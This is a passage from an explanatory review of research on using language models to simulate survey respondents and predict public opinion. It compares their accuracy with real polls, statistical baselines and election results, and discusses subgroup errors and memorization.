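Kim and Lee scored the predictions for individuals using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen answer of 1 a higher probability than a randomly chosen answer of 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A model can be good at telling supporters from opponents and still be badly wrong about how many supporters there are. Suppose three people said yes to a question and two said no. The model predicted a probability of yes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three who said yes, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the two who said no. There are six ways to pair a yes with a no, and the person who said yes has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Lowering all five probabilities by 0.2 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the predicted share of yes answers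 would fall from 52% to 32%, when the real share is 60%.

These are the results from the current version:

| Task | AUC for individuals | Correlation with the public's answers | Predicted percentages within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | 0.87 | above 0.98 | 92% |
| Missing years | 0.83 | above 0.98 | 74% |
| Unasked questions | 0.70 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

The first version reported an AUC of 0.729 and a correlation of 0.67 for unasked questions, so the revision did not change the overall result.

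The high accuracy for missing years comes largely from human answers to the same question in other years. Opinions on most subjects change slowly, so the best guide to a question's result in 1996 is its result in 1994 or 1998. A simple trend line for each question had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the model, but it needs at least two other years of data. The model is more useful when only one other year is available, although its average error was then 5.1 points.

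Some of the recovered trends can be checked against other polls. In the 1990s, the GSS stopped asking about busing Black and white children between school districts, and the model predicted that opinion had barely changed since. Gallup asked a closely matched question in 2019, and its result was very near the model's estimate for that year. Other trends have less support. The GSS had asked only twice, in the 1990s, how often people refused meat for moral or environmental reasons, and the model estimated that roughly a quarter of Americans often or always did so in 2018.

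### What the language model adds

The language model added little when predicting skipped answers. Kim and Lee compared it with matrix factorization, a method common in recommender systems that predicts answers from patterns in who answered what, without using the wording of the questions. Matrix factorization scored 0.856, and the model with Alpaca scored 0.868.

An unasked question has no survey responses, so only its wording connects it to the other questions. The choice of language model therefore matters much more than it does for questions with responses. In an earlier version of the study, the AUC for unasked questions was 0.571 with RoBERTa, 0.693 with GPT-J and 0.733 with Alpaca. GPT-J and Alpaca are both much larger than RoBERTa, and GPT-J had no post-training, so most of the useful knowledge probably came from pre-training.

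That knowledge seems to cover which opinions go together better than how common each opinion is. This would be unsurprising, because people arguing about a policy show which beliefs support it but seldom mention what percentage of the country agrees. The percentage also depends on exactly how the survey words the question. Alternatively, Alpaca may have learned more about public opinion than 50 numbers per question could convey.

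GPT-4o is much larger than Kim and Lee's own model but did not do clearly better. Kim and Lee prompted it with the traits of people from the 2018 GSS and their answers to ten other questions. It predicted 70.3% of answers correctly, compared with 67.2% for their own model on unasked questions. The comparison favours GPT-4o because the ten questions were those most strongly correlated with the target question, and nobody could calculate those correlations for a question that had never been asked.

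Kim and Lee also warn that their "unasked" questions resemble others in the GSS. Their results therefore do not show how well the model would predict opinions on topics the survey has never covered, such as K-pop.

### The people and opinions that were hardest to predict

On all three tasks, the model was less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, for racial minorities and for independents. The differences were small. For missing years, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those who had not finished high school, and 0.013 higher for the highest income group than for the lowest.

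Opinions linked to ideology were easier to predict. In the first version, the AUC for missing years was about 0.94 for two questions on abortion but 0.57 for dissatisfaction with work. But ideology explains only about 5% of the differences in accuracy between questions, so the model also predicted many non-political answers well.

A shortage of writing by Black or less educated Americans could explain the differences in accuracy between groups. Kim and Lee tested this by repeating the comparison with matrix factorization, which uses no text and so cannot have a bias from pre-training. It was less accurate for much the same groups. They concluded that the more likely cause is that these groups' opinions are less correlated with one another, so one answer is less useful for predicting another.

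This comparison with matrix factorization is one of the few direct tests of whether pre-training causes subgroup errors, but it covers only the two tasks in which the text matters less, because matrix factorization cannot predict unasked questions. Both methods also learned from a survey in which only about 14% of respondents each year are Black, so a lack of examples could have made both less accurate for this group.

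### Training a model on the percentages themselves

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained the language model itself on survey answers, rather than on partisan tweets and news as earlier experiments had. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the percentage of each of 22 groups that chose each answer. Each prompt gave a question and the name of a group, and training moved the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards the group's real percentages.

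The researchers trained four base models and tested them on about 500 OpinionQA questions from Pew surveys they had left out, and on 133 GSS questions. They measured the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so lower figures are better:

| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best zero-shot prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
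| Llama 3 70B, best zero-shot prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A second sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46% on OpinionQA and 39% to 42% on the GSS, although the OpinionQA averages they list for the four models give a range of 32% to 40%. Adding five example questions and their results to the prompt, without any training, helped much less.

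The gain was fairly even across groups. In each of the 22 groups, training Llama 2 7B closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and a second sample of people. Predictions for groups that were not in the training data improved about as much. SubPOP has no results by age, yet training closed 55% of the gap for people under 30 and 44% for those over 65. Predictions were still less accurate for people over 65 than for any other age group.

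Before training on survey data, Llama 2 7B's answers did not follow the pattern of real differences between education groups. Naming a different group in the prompt did not bring its answers closer to that group's. After training on survey data from only two levels of education, its predictions for four other levels followed the human pattern, with larger differences between groups whose schooling was further apart.

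The model could not have learned directly from the Pew data what people over 65 thought about the test questions. Its predictions for them must have drawn on the groups it had trained on, or on associations formed in pre-training. Training on a quarter of the data also produced 72% to 78% of the total gain. Both results suggest that the base model had learned more about American opinion than its nearly even answers indicated, and that some of the training taught it to express this as percentages. If so, an error after a zero-shot prompt is poor evidence that the information was missing from the pre-training text.

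### Is a prompted model better than a simple table?

If a survey has already asked a question, a researcher can predict further answers to it without a language model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this with a lookup table built from half of the survey data. For a white woman with a college degree in the South, for example, the table gives the most common answer among similar people in that half. The researchers compared the table's predictions with those of four post-trained models on people from the other half.

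Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one forest for each of 30 yes-or-no questions in the World Values Survey and tested it on 384 people. The best results from the two studies were:

| Test | Best prompted model | Method trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 30 yes-or-no questions | 71% | 75% (random forest) |
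| GSS, 10 questions | 59% | 59% (lookup table), 62% (logistic regression) |
| World Values Survey, 16 questions with answer scales | 28% | 39% (lookup table) |

*Percentage of individual answers predicted correctly.*

Trained on only 1% of the survey, or about 940 people, the random forest was 71.6% accurate, slightly better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A pollster who can afford one ordinary-sized survey may therefore gain nothing from replacing further respondents with a prompted model.

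The models scored low on the answer scales partly because guessing an exact number is hard. But they also did worse than the table when Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses. The models were much better at predicting the answers of the public as a whole, especially when they stated a probability for each option instead of choosing one.

The models also relied too heavily on demographic traits. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. That is an extreme case, and the typical excess on the GSS questions was 3 to 10 percentage points. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama 3.3 70B was better at guessing individual answers. None of the four was a base model, so the exaggeration could come from post-training.

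Sinacola and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over several small models, was 68% for Europeans and about 54% for people in the Middle East and South Asia. The gap may reflect a shortage of training text from those regions, or opinions there may be harder to predict from the same traits. The study did not report the forests' accuracy by region, which would help distinguish these explanations. Post-training also had some effect, though the evidence is mixed. A version of Llama 3 8B with fewer content restrictions was about five points more accurate on average than the original, and its accuracy in Southeast Asia rose from 52% to 59%, but the equivalent version of Mistral 7B was ten points less accurate than the original.

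*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a way to use both sources, and applies it to opinions in the GSS. A model first predicts the answers of a very large number of people whose traits are known from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A smaller survey then measures how wrong the model is:

estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

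If the model predicts 60% support, but support among survey respondents is on average 5 points lower than the model predicted for them, the estimate is 55%. This correction removes most of the model's bias, whatever its source, and good predictions make the estimate more precise than one from the survey alone. The correction cannot be applied to a question that nobody has answered.

### Inference or recall?

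Pew, the GSS and the World Values Survey all publish their results, so some of the correct predictions could be recall. Recall would overstate how well a model would do on a new question.

Kim and Lee used the 2021 GSS to test whether their language models were recalling survey answers from their training text. That text dated from September 2021 or earlier, so they reasoned that it would not contain the 2021 answers. If the models had relied on recall, accuracy should have dropped for that year. It did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks, and was slightly higher for skipped answers. This makes direct recall of the 2021 answers unlikely. But when opinions are stable, recalling the 2018 results would help predict the 2021 answers almost as well.

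A stronger test uses questions that no one has answered when the model makes its predictions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran such a test with a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the traits and earlier answers of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, 258 questions in all. The model then answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey as if it were each person. The researchers publicly registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

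The researchers converted answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked the 22 questions by their average answer. Half of the model's averages were within about 0.06 of the survey's. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. The model also predicted which questions would divide city residents from county residents (0.88) and Black from white residents (0.68).

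Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so those older results might have been in the model's training data. When Bafna and colleagues excluded these questions, the correlation for the averages rose to 0.80. GPT-4.1 may still have learned from polls on similar subjects, but it could not have memorized the results for the other 12 questions. This is good evidence that a model can infer something about public opinion on a new question, at least when it has hundreds of earlier answers from each person. The size of the correlation is uncertain because there are so few questions, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.90 for the full set.

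The same survey shows why success on repeated questions can be misleading. For 44 questions asked in both 2025 and 2026, the two years' rankings correlated at 0.98. A model that had memorised the 2025 results would have looked far better on these questions than GPT-4.1 did on the new ones.

The model could not reliably predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). The differences between the two groups were so small that two random halves of the human sample agreed only weakly about them (0.35), so this failure is weak evidence about political bias. The distribution of the model's answers also differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. Further training on earlier Baltimore surveys improved the model's ranking of questions by how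 much people disagreed, but not its ranking by average answer.

Some of the largest errors concerned local knowledge. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%. Bafna and colleagues suggest that models generally express ignorance too rarely. The training text may also contribute, since people who know nothing about Homeland rarely write about it. Collecting text from a more representative set of writers would not correct this omission.

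## Pew's 2026 test of AI stand-ins for its own panel

Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the human answers in OpinionQA, published its own test of silicon samples, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, on 30 September 2026. Its researchers used the profiles of real panel members to build "digital twins" (language models that imitate particular people), then compared the twins' answers with Pew's polls.

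The AI stand-ins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew also found that the stand-ins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

A model can exaggerate differences between groups and produce near-unanimous answers if it gives each synthetic respondent the most likely answer for that person's group. If 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the simulated support will be 100% and 0%, even when the model has learned both figures correctly. An error like this would not show that anything was wrong with the training text.

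Shor and colleagues also found larger errors for Republicans in every model they tested, using a different survey. For Black adults, some of the extra error may come from the polls, because a smaller group has a wider margin of error. That can't explain the larger errors for Republicans, who make up a large part of any national sample. Either pre-training or post-training could be responsible for those errors, as in Shor and colleagues' tests.

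Pew Research Center was not neutral about the method, having stated in a published question-and-answer piece that it interviews only real people and has ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them. It accepted, however, that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. Others in the industry are more interested in the method. Gallup had announced by June 2026 that it was researching it, and start-ups have raised millions of dollars to produce synthetic marketing surveys, according to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026).

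### Close on Trump, far off on zoning

The most detailed figures come from Verasight, an American company founded by academics. It sells surveys of people, so it benefits if synthetic surveys fail. But it has described its methods at length, and it invited other polling and market researchers to submit the questions for one of its tests.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes the first test, which used 1,500 adults whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. Each persona prompt gave a person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and asked for the single answer that person was most likely to choose. On approval of Donald Trump, the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the OpenAI model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

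On the approval question, an average error of 4 points per answer option means that about 10% of the synthetic answers were in the wrong place. The question had five options, so the errors add up to about 20 points, but this counts each misplaced answer twice, once where it was added and once where it is missing. In total, 39% of the synthetic respondents approved of Trump, compared with 42% of the real ones.

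The average error for racial and age groups was 8 points. The model predicted that 85% of Black respondents would disapprove of Trump, but 70% did. For respondents in the "other race" category, it predicted 40%, but 60% did. It also misclassified about a fifth of the individuals who disapproved of Trump as approving. Errors in the opposite direction offset these in the total.

Morris then asked about a less familiar subject, a proposal to limit cities' power to restrict the building of homes:

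| | Survey | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The prompt can explain why no persona answered "don't know". If 29% of every kind of person are unsure, "don't know" is never the most likely answer for any persona, so a model that follows the instruction will never choose it. The error on the proposal itself needs another explanation, because even among real respondents who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the model's figure. The training text may contain more articles in favour of building more homes than against it, but Morris did not examine that text.

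### More information, but not reliably better answers

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested whether longer personas would improve predictions. The company added people's turnout records from voter files and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, told the model to reason step by step, and also tried GPT-5. The fullest version improved predictions of how people would vote for Congress the most, but it worsened predictions of Trump's approval. The errors on immigration remained large in every version.

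*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) offers an explanation. A statistical regression learns from survey answers how much weight to give each trait. A prompted model has not been fitted to those answers, so it can give a new trait too much weight. For example, someone who supports the tariffs may dislike Trump for other reasons, and a model that treats the tariff answer as decisive will wrongly predict that this person likes him.

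The errors were larger on subjects outside politics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff compared 2,000 adults with a matched synthetic sample, using questions that other researchers had submitted. On 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option. The questions had nearly six options each, so more than 40% of the synthetic answers would have to move to a different option to match the adults' answers. Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of the main analysis because the model did so badly on them.

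Errors were larger still on consumer questions, averaging 19.8 points in Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee. It also overestimated the figures for well-known brands and missed regional differences. The brand errors do look like an effect of the training text, in which a famous brand must appear far more often than a regional one, but this effect reflects what people write about rather than who is writing. Adding information about related purchases reduced some of the errors, but not enough to make the results usable.

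### A synthetic poll built from census records

In their June 2026 report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and added information about each person's local area, such as median income and 2020 vote. Because the census records contain no political opinions, they estimated each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits from the answers of about 15,000 people in earlier Verasight surveys.

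GPT-5.4 read each profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. For example, it might give someone a 65% chance of approving of Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of being unsure. The researchers then weighted the results as they would weight an ordinary poll.

| Question or group | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
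| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| **All 16 questions, whole public** | **6.6** |
| All 16 questions, independents | 10.4 |
| All 16 questions, Republicans | 11.7 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats | 13.8 |

On Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, the errors were about as large as Verasight would expect from a second poll of 1,000 real people. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in those answers, and pollsters have published thousands of results that the model could have learned from. By contrast, the model's training ended before the American operation in Venezuela, and party is a poor guide to whether someone has heard the news.

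Increasing the synthetic sample from 500 people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because the errors came from the model's predictions rather than from random sampling. Telling the model to reason through each profile before answering reduced the error more, from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

GPT-5.4 caused only part of the remaining error. Morris and colleagues found that the estimated political traits differed from real survey totals by about 3.6 points, and they attribute the other 3 points or so to the language model. That division is rough, since an error in the number of Democrats affects a question about Trump much more than a question about the budget. Still, it means that the model's share of the error can't be read directly from the result, and only some of that share could come from pre-training.

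### Exaggeration in one test and flattening in another

Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. In THESEUS, the simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and the simulated Republicans not right-leaning enough, as if the model had pulled both towards an even split. Several differences in method could explain this apparent contradiction.

One difference between the tests is the form of the answer. Suppose 85% of Democrats oppose a policy, and a model gives each Democrat a 70% probability of opposing it. If each synthetic Democrat gives only the most likely answer, opposition comes out at 100%, which exaggerates the group's opinion. If the researchers average the same model's probabilities, opposition comes out at 70%, which understates it. Morris's first test asked for the single most likely answer and found exaggerated polarisation, particularly among Black respondents.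 THESEUS asked for probabilities, but it also used a newer model and different profiles.

The estimated political traits may also have contributed. Morris and colleagues describe using a separate statistical model to predict each trait from demographics and geography. Among people who are equally likely to be Democrats or Republicans by these measures, nearly all the real Democrats voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. But if a program draws party and vote separately, only about half of the synthetic Democrats in this group will have voted for her. The language model then receives many profiles of Democrats who voted for Trump, and reasonably predicts middling opinions for them.

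Whether this happened depends on how well the statistical models preserved the links between the traits. If it did, it would explain a result that puzzled the researchers, which was that the model did not pull Black people, young people and college graduates towards an even split in the same way, even though all three groups lean Democratic. Race, age and education came from real census records, while party was an estimate. Pew's twins should not have had this problem, because each twin's party and other traits came from the same real panelist.

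The subject of the question also matters. Ratto gave three models the same kind of persona prompt on subjects from health to crime. On some questions about people's experiences, such as their access to services, the models missed real differences between groups. On others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

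Over all the questions, Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities. A shortage of writing by these people may be part of the reason, but it is probably not all of it, because models trained on much the same public web text often differed in how they misrepresented a group.

### An election after the predictions

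For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight used GPT-6 Sol to predict 14 competitive races five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, so the model could not recall the results. The company drew 1,000 personas for each state from a file adjusted to match the 2024 result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then asked the model for the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

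| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large misses extra weight. It measures misses in the margin between the two candidates, so an 8-point miss means each candidate's share was off by about 4 points.

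This kind of error combines a lean shared by all the races with misses that differ from race to race:

(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (typical miss after removing the lean)²

With the shared lean removed, the error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic respondents and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1 points, for the polling averages. The synthetic predictions were less than a point worse on this measure, and with only 14 races that difference could be chance. Verasight's summary that synthetic samples did not match real polls is correct, but the polls were not very accurate either. Both sets of errors are provisional because the company used preliminary election returns.

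The direction of the lean is more relevant to pre-training. The predictions favoured Republicans, although Ceron and colleagues found a surplus of left-leaning documents in training sets, which might suggest the opposite lean. The personas probably explain much of this, since Verasight had adjusted them to match an election that Trump won, and some voters had changed their minds or stayed at home by 2026. The polls leaned the same way without using a language model. A partisan error in a silicon sample may therefore come from the human data used to build it, and can hide an opposite lean in the model.

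Verasight also compared its synthetic voters with groups in a large CNN voter poll. The synthetic voters reproduced the direction of the demographic divides fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the divides too small. As in THESEUS, the researchers had asked for probabilities. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had the same difficulty with independents in the ANES, presumably because neither model could use a firm party loyalty or a past vote to predict these people's answers.

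### Agents built from interviews

The profiles in Verasight's tests consisted of a few traits and a handful of opinions. Park and colleagues gave models far more information in *AI simulations grounded in rich self-reports increase accuracy and reduce distortion*. They built simulated people, or agents, from long interviews with more than 1,000 individuals. Each agent had the transcript of one person's interview and answered survey questions as that person. Park and colleagues report that accuracy varied less between racial and ideological groups for these agents than for agents that had only demographic traits.

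*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Toubia, 2025) reports that the agents' relative accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85%. Relative accuracy is the share of answers the agents got right divided by the share that people repeated when asked again.

But high relative accuracy does not guarantee accurate percentages. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, and people repeat their answers 90% of the time. A program that answers "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 80% divided by 90%, or 89%. Yet it uses no information about any individual, and its estimate of public opinion, 100%, is 20 points too high. Many GSS questions are less lopsided than this and have more than two options, so the example is not a reason to dismiss the agents' score. It shows how Park and colleagues could report success with rich profiles while Pew reported failure,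 since Pew mainly tested whether the twins reproduced its poll results.

Toubia's paper is much less encouraging about digital twins. Its twins came from a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions, but their answers to new questions correlated only weakly with those of the people they imitated. Toubia also built twins with Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on results from psychology experiments, and judged its performance unsatisfactory. Possible reasons included the underlying Llama model, the prompt format and the difference between the new questions and those used to train Centaur.

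Verasight's results do not refute the interview study either. A voter file records whether someone voted, but not why. The political opinions in THESEUS were estimated from other people's answers, so its agents did not represent real individuals in the way that Park and colleagues' agents did. Morris also tried putting 50 other people's profiles and answers in the prompt, which raised GPT-4o-mini's average error from 4 points to 6, but those examples added no information about the person whose answer the model had to predict.

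A model told only that someone is a 50-year-old Black Republican has to rely on what it has learned about Black people and Republicans. It can rely less on these stereotypes if it also has an interview in which the person explains why they distrust the police or support a higher minimum wage. The added detail can reduce an error caused by one-sided training text without changing the text. It also makes the remaining errors harder to interpret, because an accurate answer may come from the interview rather than from pre-training.

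A model may still give the extra information the wrong weight. The information also does not restore the range of answers when the prompt asks only for the most likely one, because even a detailed profile leaves doubt about what a person thinks. An interview records what someone thought at the time, so if the interview and the model's training data both predate the American operation in Venezuela, neither contains that person's reaction to it.
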